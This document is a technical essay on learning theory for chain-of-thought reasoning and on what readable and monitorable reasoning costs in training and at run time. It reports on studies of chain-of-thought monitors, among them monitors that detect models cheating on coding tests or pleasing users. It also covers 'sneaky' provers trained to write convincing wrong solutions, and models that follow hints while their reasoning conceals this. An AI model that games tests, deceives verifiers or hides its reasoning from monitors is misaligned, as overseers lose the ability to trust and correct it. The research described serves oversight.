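| Hard in the required form, easy without it | Three checklists; scorecards with weights of 0 or 1 | The search becomes fast, though the learner may need more examples | Try other readable forms. If none works, count the search time as a cost of legibility |
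| Hard in every form | A growing number of checklists; trees with up to N leaves, assuming LWE is hard | The worst-case running time stays high | Don't blame the form. Look for more informative data or a narrower problem, and measure the cost of any size limit separately |
| Easy in the required form and without it | One checklist of any length; short if-then chains | The search was already fast | Keep the form, and check whether it costs accuracy or extra examples |

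## Supplying the reasoning steps in the training data

Requiring a hypothesis to take a particular form can't make the search for it faster, but including the reasoning behind each answer in the training data can. With that reasoning, some problems that are hard to learn whatever form the hypothesis takes become easy. This is the best theoretical reason to expect explicit reasoning to reduce the computation needed for training.

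Each training example contains a question and its final answer under answer-only supervision, and also the intermediate steps under step supervision. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* compares the two using the model described earlier, in which a single next-token generator f writes T tokens, one at a time, and the last token is the answer. Both learners are tested only on the final answer, so any difference between them comes from the training data.

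### How many examples the steps save

Suppose a secret string has 200 binary digits, and the first 100 are zeros. If a text matches the start of the string, the generator writes the string's next digit. Otherwise it writes 0. Each question is a row of between 1 and 100 zeros, with every length equally likely. The generator writes 100 tokens, and the last one is the answer, so the answer to a row of k zeros is digit k + 100 of the string.

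If the training data contains only answers, each example reveals one of the hundred unknown digits. A learner with fewer than 50 examples must guess the answers to more than half of the questions, so if the digits are random, it gets at least a quarter of the answers wrong on average. If the data also includes the reasoning steps, the example for a row of k zeros shows digits k + 1 to k + 100, which include the answers to every question of k zeros or fewer. Ten random examples then reveal the answers to about 91 of the hundred questions on average.

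*Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* uses a version of this example with infinite strings. The generators have a VC dimension of 1, but the question-to-answer rules they produce have a VC dimension of T. In general, if the generators have VC dimension D, answer-only learning needs at most about T × D examples, and *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* proves that some classes need that many. With step supervision, about D × log T are enough. For D = 10 and T = 1,000, learning takes roughly 100 examples with step supervision and up to 10,000 without it, ignoring factors that depend on the error tolerance and failure probability.

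The proof counts the ways generators from the class can behave on the sample. With the steps, m examples contain mT partial texts that the generator had to extend by one token, and a class of VC dimension D can extend them in at most about (mT)^D ways. Without the steps, the learner doesn't know what the generator had already written at each point. There are up to 2^T possibilities for each question, so the count rises to about (m2^T)^D. The number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of the count, so it grows with log T when the steps are supplied and with T when they aren't.

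Three papers from 2026 sharpened these bounds. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* removed the log T, so the number of worked examples needed doesn't depend on the length of the chain. It also showed that with answers alone, the number of examples needed can grow at almost any rate between constant and linear in T, so there is no standard penalty for leaving the steps out. Li (2026), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought*, found the best possible rate. Up to a constant factor, learning to reproduce a whole chain takes no more examples in the worst case than learning to predict one token. Li's learner is impractical because it builds an enormous graph for every new question. *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* reaches the same rate for binary tokens by training several generators on random resamples of the data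 and combining their votes on each token. For chains of 1,000 tokens and a 1% failure probability, 18 generators are enough.

For a finite class, supplying the reasoning steps may not improve the guarantee. Each generator produces exactly one question-to-answer rule, however long the chain, so the earlier formula based on ln |H| applies with or without the steps. With 3.5 billion candidates and the usual tolerances, it gives 532 examples in both cases.

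Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty (2025), in *CoT Information*, explain when the steps help even here. They consider every candidate whose answers are wrong on more than a fraction ε of questions. Let p be the highest probability that any such candidate matches both the steps and the answer of the true rule on a random question. Then −ln p replaces ε in the formula. If every such candidate differs from the true rule in its steps or its answer on at least half of the questions, p is at most 0.5, and 39 examples are enough instead of 532. If the steps are the same sentence whichever rule is in use, p can be as high as 0.95, and the number of examples needed hardly changes.

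### Fitting a scorecard that reads its own output

The difference in computing time is much larger. A generator might work like a scorecard on the last three digits of the text, writing 1 if at most one of them is 1 and 0 otherwise. Starting from 110, it writes 0, 1, 1 and 0, and the final 0 is the answer.

A learner that sees all four digits can turn each one into an inequality. If a, b and c are the unknown weights of the three digits, from left to right, and t is the threshold, then

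a + b < t, a ≥ t, c ≥ t, b + c < t.

Linear programming solves a system like this in polynomial time, as it did for the bank's scorecard with unrestricted weights. A longer chain only adds more inequalities.

A learner that sees only the final 0 cannot determine which three digits the scorecard used to produce it. There are eight possibilities, and each implies a different set of inequalities. With ten such examples, there are about a billion combinations.

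*A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* proves that no polynomial-time method can learn repeated scorecards from answers alone, even improperly and even if it only has to do noticeably better than a coin flip. In the proof, a scorecard reading its own output simulates a small circuit, with each gate's output appearing somewhere in the chain. The proof assumes that such circuits are hard to learn, which follows from standard cryptographic assumptions such as the difficulty of breaking RSA encryption. Joshi, Magen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers*, extended the result to much shorter chains, whose length grows only slightly faster than the logarithm of the number of digits the scorecard reads. *A Theory of Online Learning with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) finds a similar gap for learners that receive cases one at a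 time and get feedback after each prediction.

Repeated scorecards are therefore hard to learn from answers alone, whatever form the learner's model takes. Letting the bank's outsider use a neural network wouldn't help, and neither would collecting more decisions of the same kind. The obstacle is computing time, since a learner with unlimited time can succeed with a number of examples proportional to d², where d is the number of digits the scorecard reads.

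### Proper learners do as well as improper ones

In this setting, *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* reports, "We do not observe any gaps between proper and improper learning." All its successful learners are proper, meaning that their predictor runs a generator from the target's class, and all its hardness results also apply to improper learners. In these results, requiring a learner of repeated scorecards to answer with a scorecard and write out its steps makes learning no harder.

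This depends on choosing generators that are easy to fit one token at a time. When T = 1, the model is the same as ordinary learning, so a developer who required a generator made of three checklists would face the 3-colouring problem again, with or without step supervision.

Many generators may fit all the worked steps. Li later proved that a proper learner that picks one of them at random can need more examples than the best learner, though only by a factor of about log T. The voting method avoids this increase, but it is improper, because a vote among scorecards need not be a scorecard. It also multiplies the computation for each token by the number of voters.

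*Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* shows how to get back to a single generator. The voters write chains for new questions, and one generator from the class learns to imitate them. With 10,000 worked examples and chains of 1,000 tokens, this takes about 160,000 additional questions, but nobody has to write solutions for them. The computation may be harder because the voters sometimes make mistakes. There may then be no generator that fits their chains exactly, so the method assumes that a program can find the best imperfect fit.

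### Ten relevant digits among a hundred

Parity is the standard example of a problem that training on answers handles badly. Each input has 100 random binary digits, and the answer is 1 if an odd number of ten particular digits are 1. The learner isn't told which ten, and there are about 1.7 × 10^13 possibilities.

The answers contain enough information to identify the correct set. Any wrong set of ten gives the right answer on exactly half of all inputs, so each example eliminates about half of the remaining wrong sets. After 51 examples, there is at least a 99% probability that only the correct set remains.

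Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights in whichever direction reduces the average error. This works when a partly correct rule is better than a wrong one, but a network that has found nine of the ten relevant digits still does no better than guessing. Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, prove that when the number of relevant digits grows in proportion to the input length, the gradient contains almost no information about which digits matter. Exponentially small errors in computing the gradient can hide that information, and the learner then stays close to chance after any polynomial number of updates. *From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention* (2024) shows that finding k relevant digits among n takes at least on the order of n^k updates, or 10^20 for ten digits among a hundred, ignoring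 constants.

Each example could also show the calculation in steps that combine two digits at a time. If the 4th and 17th digits are relevant, the first step might be 1 only when exactly one of them is 1. Each later step combines the previous result with another relevant digit, and the ninth gives the answer. To find which two digits produce the first step, a learner only has to test 4,950 pairs. Later steps have slightly more possible pairs because they can use earlier results, but the nine searches together cover only about 48,000 pairs.

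Gradient descent can also find these pairs. Kim and Suzuki assume that the number of relevant digits is a power of two, break the calculation into a tree of two-digit steps, and train a one-layer transformer on it. They prove that the network can learn any such parity in one gradient update if it receives the correct earlier steps when predicting each new one. It can also learn from chains it generates itself if extra data let it check whether its intermediate steps are sound, and the number of updates then grows only logarithmically.

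Their network's design makes the task much easier. A fixed component turns the average of two digits into their parity, so the network only has to learn which two digits to select.

Parity is hard for gradient-type learners, but not for computers in general. Each example is a linear equation in arithmetic modulo 2, and Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook method for solving simultaneous equations, finds the ten digits from a number of examples proportional to the input length. For inputs of 100 digits, this takes on the order of a million operations. Kim and Suzuki note that the lower bound covers learners that receive only averaged gradients. In principle, even a neural network can solve the problem in polynomial time if its training processes examples individually. Elimination fails once some of the answers are wrong, much as ordinary algebra fails in the learning-with-errors problem. Parity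 therefore illustrates well how steps can help ordinary training, but repeated scorecards are stronger evidence because the hardness there applies to every fast method.

### When correct steps come from different people

The results so far assume that one generator wrote all the steps, but real training sets combine many sources. Joshi and colleagues give the example of MathInstruct, which pools 13 collections of worked mathematics, some written in prose and others as computer programs. They ask whether differences in style matter when every step and answer is correct.

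Which reasoning steps the training data includes can matter a great deal. The bank approves anyone who passes one of three checklists, which is the same as meeting all four requirements in the rewritten rule. One clerk works through the requirements and notes the result of each, and another does the same with the checklists. If the file contains only the first clerk's notes on approvals and the second clerk's notes on rejections, anyone could reconstruct the notes from the decisions alone, because every approval shows four requirements met and every rejection shows three checklists failed. The file leaves out the useful notes, which are the first clerk's on rejections, showing which requirement the applicant failed, and the second clerk's on approvals, showing which checklist the applicant passed.

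Joshi and colleagues use this idea in their proof, with a rule that is much harder to learn. They take the decryption rule from Regev's encryption scheme, which Klivans and Sherstov had used in an earlier hardness proof, and write it in two ways. In one version, all the intermediate steps are trivial whenever the answer is 1, and in the other, whenever the answer is 0. Repeated scorecards can carry out both versions, and a learner could easily learn from a full set of steps in either style. But if certain lattice problems are hard even for quantum computers, no fast learner of any form can do noticeably better than guessing when each source contributes only its trivial steps, even if every example is labeled with its source.

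A learner can still train a separate generator on each source's steps and run both on a new question. One of the two chains will almost certainly be correct, but the learner can't tell which. If the learner can tell from the question which source would have handled it, it can choose the right generator.

Learning can also be hard when a randomly chosen source writes the steps for each question and the learner doesn't know which source wrote which steps. Joshi and colleagues prove that it can remain hard with any polynomial number of such examples, even though a modest number from any one source would be enough to learn. Their proof requires the number of sources to grow slowly with the size of the problem, but they conjecture that learning can be hard with only two.

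Their third result is more encouraging. The learner starts with a large set of questions and answers and requests worked steps in rounds. In each round, it chooses the questions and a single source writes all the steps, though the source may change between rounds. The learner trains a generator after each round and combines the generators by boosting, a standard method for turning several mediocre predictors into an accurate one. The number of worked solutions it requests per round doesn't depend on the target accuracy, and the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε and of the complexity of the class. Since the final predictor combines several generators, a person following its reasoning might have to read several chains in different styles.

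These are worst-case results, and Joshi and colleagues acknowledge the common criticism that such results don't reflect how hard learning is in practice. They also note that real models benefit from mixed sources without adaptive collection. But developers already work hard to make worked solutions uniform. NuminaMath-CoT's developers, for instance, translated solutions from school exercises, olympiads and online forums into a single format. The proofs suggest that some of this work may be necessary. If so, it should be counted as part of the work of step supervision, along with writing the solutions.

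### Steps can help without being readable

These theorems require that the steps exist and that each one is easy to predict from the text before it, but not that a person can understand them. If a developer replaced every token with a fixed code word, a learner that knew the code could do exactly as well, but a human reader could not follow the steps.

As an extreme case, *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* constructs a class of generators that can imitate any Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. At each step, the generator writes one token recording the machine's new internal state, the symbol it wrote and the direction in which it moved. A machine with 20 states and three possible tape symbols has only 60 rules, and a learner can read each rule from the log the first time the machine uses it. The number of examples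 needed depends mainly on the length of the program and hardly at all on how long it runs. A log of a million such steps would be excellent training data, but few people would find it legible.

A solution can be easy to read and still leave out the step that the learner most needs. An expert may accept a proof that goes straight to the key substitution, but a network trained on it has to predict that substitution without any intermediate steps. Joshi and colleagues list missing steps among the problems that the theory doesn't yet cover. *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* also cites work in which training on correct steps fails to produce an accurate predictor even for simple planning tasks.

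So learning is easier because the steps are explicit. Legibility helps indirectly, because many of the available steps are in textbooks, forum answers and other text that people wrote for one another. A developer who needs worked solutions will often find readable ones the easiest to obtain. That advantage shrinks if a program can generate suitable steps in another notation.

### When training rewards only the final answer

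Reinforcement learning on final answers supplies no reasoning steps. The model writes its own, and the training program rewards it if the answer is right. On a yes-or-no question such as parity, a model that guesses is right half the time, whatever steps it wrote, so at first the reward gives little indication of which steps to keep.

Theoretical work has identified two ways useful steps can emerge anyway. One is for earlier training to have included a few. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) studies a model trained on a mixture of short demonstrations of parity and long ones that contain the worked steps. When the long ones are rare, next-token prediction alone needs extreme amounts of data or computation. If reinforcement learning follows, a simplified linear model can learn efficiently as long as the share of long demonstrations isn't exponentially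 small in the number of digits. Training on rewards makes the long responses more common.

The other way is to include questions that need only a few steps. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) analyse a small transformer that has to follow a path through a graph and can't find the end without writing down intermediate vertices. They prove that rewarding only the final answer leads the transformer to move along the path one vertex at a time. A person can follow this method, and it also works on longer paths than those in training. But the transformer learns it only if simple examples make up a large enough part of the training data. As their share approaches zero, learning becomes infeasible.

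Leaving out the steps may not greatly increase the number of examples that reinforcement learning needs. *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* cites a proof by Jia, Rakhlin and Xie that learning from outcomes is statistically no harder than learning from feedback on each step, up to factors polynomial in the length of the chain. The proof does not settle how much computation the learner needs, so a developer without worked solutions may have enough information in the answers but still need far more computing time to discover the steps.

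## Measuring what readable chain of thought costs in training

When reinforcement learning rewards only final answers, a model can write its steps in any form that leads to the right answer. A developer who wants readable steps has to add pressure towards them, such as a reward for keeping to one language. The drawback is the accuracy the model loses compared with training without this pressure, or the extra compute it needs to reach the same accuracy.

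### A fair comparison

A developer can measure how much requiring a readable chain of thought reduces performance by starting two training runs from the same base model, with the same questions and compute, and applying the requirement to only one. Comparing the readable model with the base model can hide the loss. If ordinary training would have raised accuracy from 50% to 56% and readable training raises it to 54%, the readable model has improved, but its accuracy is two points lower than it would have been without the requirement.

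Both models also need a readability score, so that researchers can compare the loss in accuracy with the gain in readability. Researchers don't agree on how to produce one. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) lists earlier work that relied on weak verifier models, AI judges or human raters. The choice of score can even reverse a result. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, trained models to describe how hints and other additions to a question affected their answers. They measured how often a monitor noticed that an addition had changed the answer. Some answers would have been the same without the addition, so they could only calculate an upper and a lower bound. On one task, training raised the score based on the upper bound by 12 points and lowered the score based on the lower bound by 6.

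Repeating each run matters too. *Why2Speak* (2026) reports that runs with the same accuracy reward but different random seeds varied more than runs with different rewards. Its reward for faithful reasoning made no measurable difference to faithfulness. A one-point gap between two single runs is therefore weak evidence that requiring readable reasoning hurts performance.

### DeepSeek's reward for keeping to one language

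The Chinese developer DeepSeek faced this trade-off when it trained an early reasoning model. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a first version, R1-Zero, that was rewarded only for correct answers and a basic layout. Its accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese.

For the next version, R1, DeepSeek added a language-consistency reward, the share of words in the chain of thought that are in the target language. A 1,000-word chain with 50 words in the wrong language scores 0.95. The training program adds this score to the other rewards.

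R1 and R1-Zero don't make a fair comparison, because R1 also learned from thousands of readable examples and went through further stages of training. DeepSeek-AI therefore tested the language reward separately by training a 7-billion-parameter model with and without it. Language consistency gradually declined without the reward but stayed stable with it. The model trained with the reward had comparable mathematics scores and slightly lower coding scores. The company accepted this loss because people preferred the more readable text.

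The test suggests a small cost, but it covers one small model that had already learned from readable examples. The reward only had to preserve the model's readable style. Getting a model to develop such a style could be harder.

### Forbidding a model to mix languages

*The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger loss. It tested QwQ-32B-Preview, a Chinese reasoning model, on 500 mathematics problems in both Chinese and English. The model switched languages in 77% of its answers to the Chinese versions, about seven times per problem on average. Blocking every English word lowered its accuracy on those versions by 5.6 percentage points, a statistically significant drop.

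Mixing languages has some advantages. The English word "undefined" takes the model one token, while the Chinese alternatives take two and are more ambiguous. Li and colleagues also examined another model at several points in its reinforcement learning. Its mixed-language answers did better than its single-language ones to the same questions, so training reinforced the mixing.

However, blocking English improved the model's performance on fill-in-the-blank questions from China's college entrance examination. The model apparently switched to English habitually, even where it reasoned better in Chinese.

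Neither result measures how training a model to use one language affects its performance. The model could mix languages during training, and the restriction applied only during the test. A model trained under the restriction might have become better at reasoning in Chinese alone. Li and colleagues acknowledge that blocking words may itself harm performance. The ban is also stricter than some readers need, since a bilingual reader may easily follow mixed text. The model switched languages in only 0.6% of its answers to the English versions, so a developer who wanted English reasoning for English questions would have had almost no switching to prevent.

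The conflict is sharper for languages in which models reason less well. In *Think Natively*, a 2025 paper on multilingual reasoning, training on accuracy alone produced the most accurate models, but they never kept to the language of the question and usually reasoned in English. *LANG* (2026) reports that prompting a 3-billion-parameter model to use the question's language raised consistency from 23.3% to 85.1% but lowered accuracy by 11.3%.

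*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) describes an experiment that inserted reasoning written in Swahili or Telugu into a model's work on questions in other languages. The model usually did better when the reasoning was first translated into English, even though the meaning was the same. The model's weaker command of Swahili and Telugu explains this better than any limit on the solutions those languages can express.

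A consistency score can also overstate how readable the text is. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) found that the method from *Think Natively* often produced text that contained enough of the target language to pass an automatic detector but still included many English and Chinese words. More generally, scoring the text during training can make it less informative, because training reinforces whatever scores well.

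### Prover-verifier games

The term "legibility tax" came to be used for such losses through an OpenAI experiment. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) first trained a GPT-4-family model on grade-school mathematics, rewarding only correct answers. The model became very accurate, but it began to solve each question in several ways, and its solutions eventually became largely unintelligible.

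They then tried to keep the solutions checkable by training a large model, the prover, against a much smaller one, the verifier:

1. They divide the training problems into two halves, one for each model.
2. The verifier learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. Its examples come from the original prover and from the provers of earlier rounds.
3. The prover receives a random instruction to be "helpful" or "sneaky". In the helpful role, it earns a reward for correct solutions that the verifier finds convincing. In the sneaky role, it earns a reward for convincing solutions with wrong answers.
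4. They add the new prover's solutions to the verifier's examples, reset both models to their original weights and begin another round.

The sneaky prover exposes weaknesses in the verifier. If confident wording is enough to earn a high score, the sneaky prover learns to write mistakes that sound confident, and the next verifier learns to mark them down. As the rounds went on, the sneaky prover needed more training to find convincing errors. The method worked best with a verifier of intermediate size. A verifier with a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute made training unstable, and one as large as the prover led to accurate solutions that were hard to read.

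Kirchner and colleagues tested whether the solutions were also easier for people to judge by giving 75 contractors 45 seconds for each one, and collected 15,983 judgements. The contractors judged the original model's solutions reliably. They became slower and less accurate on solutions from the model trained only for correctness, especially on problems that it often got wrong. They became faster and more accurate on the helpful prover's solutions from round to round, and eventually judged them as well as the original model's.

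The helpful prover was more accurate than the original model but less accurate than the one trained only for correctness. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts the helpful prover's accuracy at 60% and the correctness-only model's at 80%, and this twenty-point gap is the legibility tax.

Several features of the training could have widened the gap for reasons largely unrelated to readability. The same network had to play both roles, so half of its training rewarded wrong answers. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that this is why the helpful prover's accuracy fell towards the end of each round. The reward was also −1 for any solution that the verifier found less convincing than average, even if it was correct. Finally, the model had to find the answer and explain it in the same text. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate "may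 be overly pessimistic" because of this, and suggest using a second model to turn the working into a readable solution.

Kim and Lee tried this with Llama-2-7b-chat, a small model from 2023. They trained a solver only for accuracy, then trained a translator to rewrite its solutions for a verifier without changing the answers. On 1,024 test problems, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translator 56.9%. A prover trained by a method similar to the original game was right 22.3% of the time.

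The translator's accuracy is unsurprising, because its training rewarded it for copying the solver's answer. The more important question is whether a person could check its explanations of those answers. Kim and Lee saw shorter and better structured solutions, but did not test them with human readers. They also point out that their version of the original game did not let the prover reason before writing its solution, which may have caused much of the prover's poor result. A translator also doesn't show how the solver reached its answer, so it would be of little use to a developer who wants to monitor the solver's reasoning.

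### Rewarding reasoning that another model can follow

*Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a fair comparison, with an experiment on several versions of the same two models. The researchers cut off a model's reasoning after 25%, 50% or 75% of its length and gave each part to three "listener" models. The model that wrote the reasoning earned a reward whenever a listener continued it to the same answer, even if that answer was wrong.

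They trained on 1,250 questions and tested on four sets of reasoning problems. The table shows Qwen3-14B's average results across the four sets. An AI judge scored legibility, shown here out of 100.

| Training | Accuracy | Legibility |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 51.3% | 93.2 |
| Reward for correct answers only | 54.0% | 91.1 |
| Reward for agreement with listeners only | 48.1% | 94.7 |
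| Both rewards added together | 49.8% | 93.2 |
| Listener reward, then separate training on correct answers | 53.0% | 94.1 |

Adding the two rewards together worked badly, because the listener part rose during training but the correctness part stagnated. Training for the two goals separately recovered most of the accuracy. Sivakumaran and colleagues present this version as an improvement in both accuracy and faithfulness, which it is relative to the original model. Compared with training for correct answers alone, however, it was about one point less accurate and three points more legible. For the second model, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, the same comparison shows an accuracy loss of about 1.6 points.

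These averages give equal weight to tests of very different sizes. Three of the four have between 120 and 250 questions, so a difference of a few points on any of them could easily be chance. The fourth has 3,259 logic puzzles, and on those the separately trained Qwen model was 2.6 points less accurate than the one trained only for correct answers. Even that comparison isn't perfectly matched, because the separately trained model had an extra stage of training.

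Other recent papers report smaller losses or none. In *MedAgent-R1* (2026), a medical model's accuracy was 74.6% with no reward for faithful reasoning, 75.1% with a moderate reward and 74.1% with a strong one. Across these three settings, its faithfulness score rose from 58.7 to 82.6 to 86.2. The strong reward made the model hedge, which lowered its accuracy. The moderate reward produced most of the gain in faithfulness with no visible loss of accuracy, though differences of half a point may not hold up in repeated runs.

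*GRACE* (2026) found that rewarding only task performance made a small model's reasoning less faithful to the documents it was using. With an added reward for faithful individual steps, larger models improved in both task performance and faithfulness. But this reward came from a model trained on labelled reasoning steps, which provided information that was missing when only task performance was rewarded. Better supervision of the steps could therefore explain the gain in task performance, even if readability contributed nothing.

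A developer can also leave the rewards alone and change how the model learns from them. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) note that ordinary training can strengthen a direct route from question to answer, so that the answer no longer depends on the written reasoning. Their method, CoT Gradient, lets only the positions in the chain of thought contribute directly to the weight updates. It needs some additional computation, but a model with 7 billion parameters trained this way showed no measurable loss of accuracy on mathematics problems compared with one trained in the ordinary way. When Jia and colleagues inserted wrong hints at test time, both models followed them about equally often. The ordinary model's reasoning revealed this less and less as training went on, while the CoT Gradient model's reasoning still included the hinted value in about 90% of the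 cases where it followed the hint.

The largest model in these recent experiments is OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) first trained it to reason more briefly, which lowered its combined score for legibility and coverage on hard science questions from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. They then rewarded chains of thought that, compared with the model's other chains for the same question, made its output more predictable. This recovered 56% of the lost score and kept 80% of the reduction in length. Accuracy on two other tests stayed the same or improved, so the main drawback here was longer text, which makes the model more expensive to run.

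### Three explanations for lost accuracy

A readable model may be less accurate because the readable form cannot express the solution. For example, a model may recognise a face from thousands of small measurements that nobody could put into a useful paragraph. The resulting loss of accuracy is the approximation error of a restricted class, and more training won't remove it. Whether a solution can be expressed also depends on the network. Swahili has the words for a mathematical argument, but a model that has read little Swahili may be unable to work through the argument in that language.

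Alternatively, a readable solution may exist but be harder to find, as with the bank's three checklists. Only this explanation resembles the hardness results for proper learning. Reinforcement learning could have a similar problem if the first useful steps a model finds are usually unreadable and small changes to them rarely lead to a readable solution.

Rewarding readability may also divert some training effort from getting answers right, even when readable solutions are no harder to express or find. DeepSeek's training method shows how this can happen. The model writes a group of answers to each question. The program subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

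Suppose a group has four answers, all wrong. Two are entirely in Chinese, and two contain 20% English words. With the language reward, they score 1, 1, 0.8 and 0.8, which the adjustment turns into +1, +1, −1 and −1. A reward for accuracy alone would produce the same adjusted numbers if two of the four answers were right. The update therefore pushes the model towards wrong answers in one language as strongly as an accuracy-only reward would push it towards correct ones.

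The listener experiment shows signs of distraction. Sivakumaran and colleagues also trained versions of their models only to acknowledge hints in the question. Acknowledging a hint takes one sentence and leaves the model free to write any solution, yet accuracy fell by 4.5 points on average. Results were poor when they added the two rewards together and recovered when they trained for each separately, which also suggests a problem with the training recipe.

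### An experiment to tell them apart

A developer can separate these explanations by adding a few runs to the basic comparison. In one run, the developer replaces the readability reward with a reward for an irrelevant feature, such as the share of lines that end with a particular symbol. This control reward should vary between answers about as much as the readability reward does, and take about as long to learn. If accuracy falls as much as it does with the readability reward, distraction is enough to explain the loss.

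Another run gives the model a readable starting point. The developer takes correct solutions from the unrestricted model, rewrites them in readable form and trains a fresh copy of the base model to imitate them. Training then continues with the readability reward. A second copy should imitate the original solutions, because imitation alone might change accuracy. If the readable copy matches the unrestricted one in accuracy, the network can evidently express the solutions in readable form, and the earlier loss came from the search or from distraction.

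The rewriting needs a check, since a translator that knows the answer can invent a plausible argument for it. The listener test, in which another model or a person receives the first half of the rewritten solution without the answer and tries to finish it, would work well here.

| Additional run | If the form can't express the solution | If the solution is harder to find | If the reward is a distraction |
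|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant reward instead of readability | Little loss | Little loss | Similar loss |
| Start from readable solutions | Loss remains | Loss mostly disappears | Some loss may remain |
| Train much longer with the readability reward | Loss remains | Loss shrinks, perhaps slowly | Depends on the weight of the reward |

More than one explanation may apply. Suppose the unrestricted model reaches 80%, the readable model 70%, the model with the irrelevant reward 77%, and the model with a readable start 79%. Distraction could then account for about three of the ten lost points. Most of the other seven would come from the search, because a readable start recovered nearly all of the loss.

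Existing experiments cover only parts of this design. Kim and Lee's translator suggests that readable versions of many solutions exist, at least for grade-school mathematics. *LANG* found that giving a model hints in the question's language during training eased the conflict between consistency and accuracy. We would expect this if the main difficulty was finding the solution. But hints also supply information, so the improvement could be another benefit of better supervision.

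Even a confirmed search problem may be less serious than the one in the checklist example. A developer would also have to measure how the extra training grows with the difficulty of the problems. If requiring readable reasoning doubles the number of training steps for both ten-step and hundred-step problems, the developer can plan for it. If it doubles the number for ten-step problems but multiplies it by a thousand for hundred-step problems, the requirement is starting to resemble the demand for three checklists.

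## Measuring what readable chain of thought costs at run time

A developer pays for extra training once, but for a chain of thought every time the model answers a question. A network with N parameters performs about 2N arithmetic operations per token, by a standard rule of thumb that *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (2026) also uses. A model with 100 billion parameters that writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning therefore performs about 10^15 operations before it starts on the answer.

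Not all of this is due to readability, because a model that reasoned in some other way would also need to compute. How much is due to readability depends on what the developer would otherwise have run, which might be a larger model that writes less or a model that works through the intermediate steps in its internal numbers.

### Scoring how well a monitor does

Guan and colleagues at OpenAI studied the first alternative in *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from December 2025. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) summarises the work. In each test, one model does a task and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what the first one did. There are 13 evaluations of three kinds:

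- In an intervention evaluation, the researchers change something, for example by adding a hint to a question. The monitor has to detect whether the change affected the model's answer.
- A process evaluation uses a problem with only a few valid solutions, such as a mathematics problem that requires particular theorems. Experts list the solutions, and the monitor has to say which steps the model took.
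- In an outcome-property evaluation, the researchers can check some property of the result, such as whether a program cheats on its tests. The monitor has to predict that property.

The score, g-mean², is the true positive rate times the true negative rate. Suppose a model cheats on 20 of 100 coding tasks, and the monitor flags 18 of those 20 and 8 of the 80 honest ones. Both rates are 90%, so the score is 0.81. A monitor that never flagged anything would classify 80 of the 100 tasks correctly but score zero, and one that flagged tasks by tossing a coin would score about 0.25.

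In almost every setting, monitors that read the chain of thought did much better than monitors that saw only the model's actions and final answers. Models were also easier to monitor when they reasoned for longer. But monitorability was very low on a task designed to reveal whether a model was trying to please the user.

Guan and colleagues also tracked monitorability during two of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning runs. It rose in the early steps and then changed little. This was reassuring because Korbak and colleagues had worried that such training could let the text drift. But OpenAI points out that these are only two runs and that much larger ones could have a different effect.

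### The monitorability tax

A larger network does more computation for each token, so it can do more of its reasoning before it writes anything. To see how this affects monitoring, the researchers pretrained a family of models with amounts of compute that varied by a factor of 100. They then trained each model with reinforcement learning on the same mathematics, science and coding tasks, ran it at several levels of reasoning effort, and compared the monitorability of models with equal scores on standard tests. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could generally match the scores of a larger model run at low effort, and it was easier to monitor.

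The monitorability tax is the extra compute the smaller model uses at run time, though OpenAI also uses the term for a loss of capability. A developer who has already decided to use the extra compute could instead let the large model reason for longer. The large model would then score slightly higher than the small one but be harder to monitor.

Suppose a model with 100 billion parameters gets 70% of questions right after writing 1,000 tokens for each, and a model with 20 billion parameters needs 8,000 tokens per question to do as well. The large model performs 2 × 10^14 operations per question and the small one 3.2 × 10^14, so the tax is 60% more compute. With 3.2 × 10^14 operations, the large model could write 1,600 tokens per question. If that raised its accuracy to 72%, the tax in accuracy would be two percentage points.

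These numbers are invented. OpenAI's summary marks some compute multipliers on a chart, but it gives no overall figure for the tax and describes the loss of capability only as small. A single figure would not be very useful, because the tax depends on the sizes of the two models and on how long the larger one was already reasoning.

The study has other limitations. The researchers trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one did not fit the trend. Their capability tests covered the same subjects as the training, so the trade-off may differ on other subjects. They also left out waiting time. In the example, the small model has to generate eight times as many tokens, one after another. Even if it generated each token five times as fast, the user would wait 60% longer.

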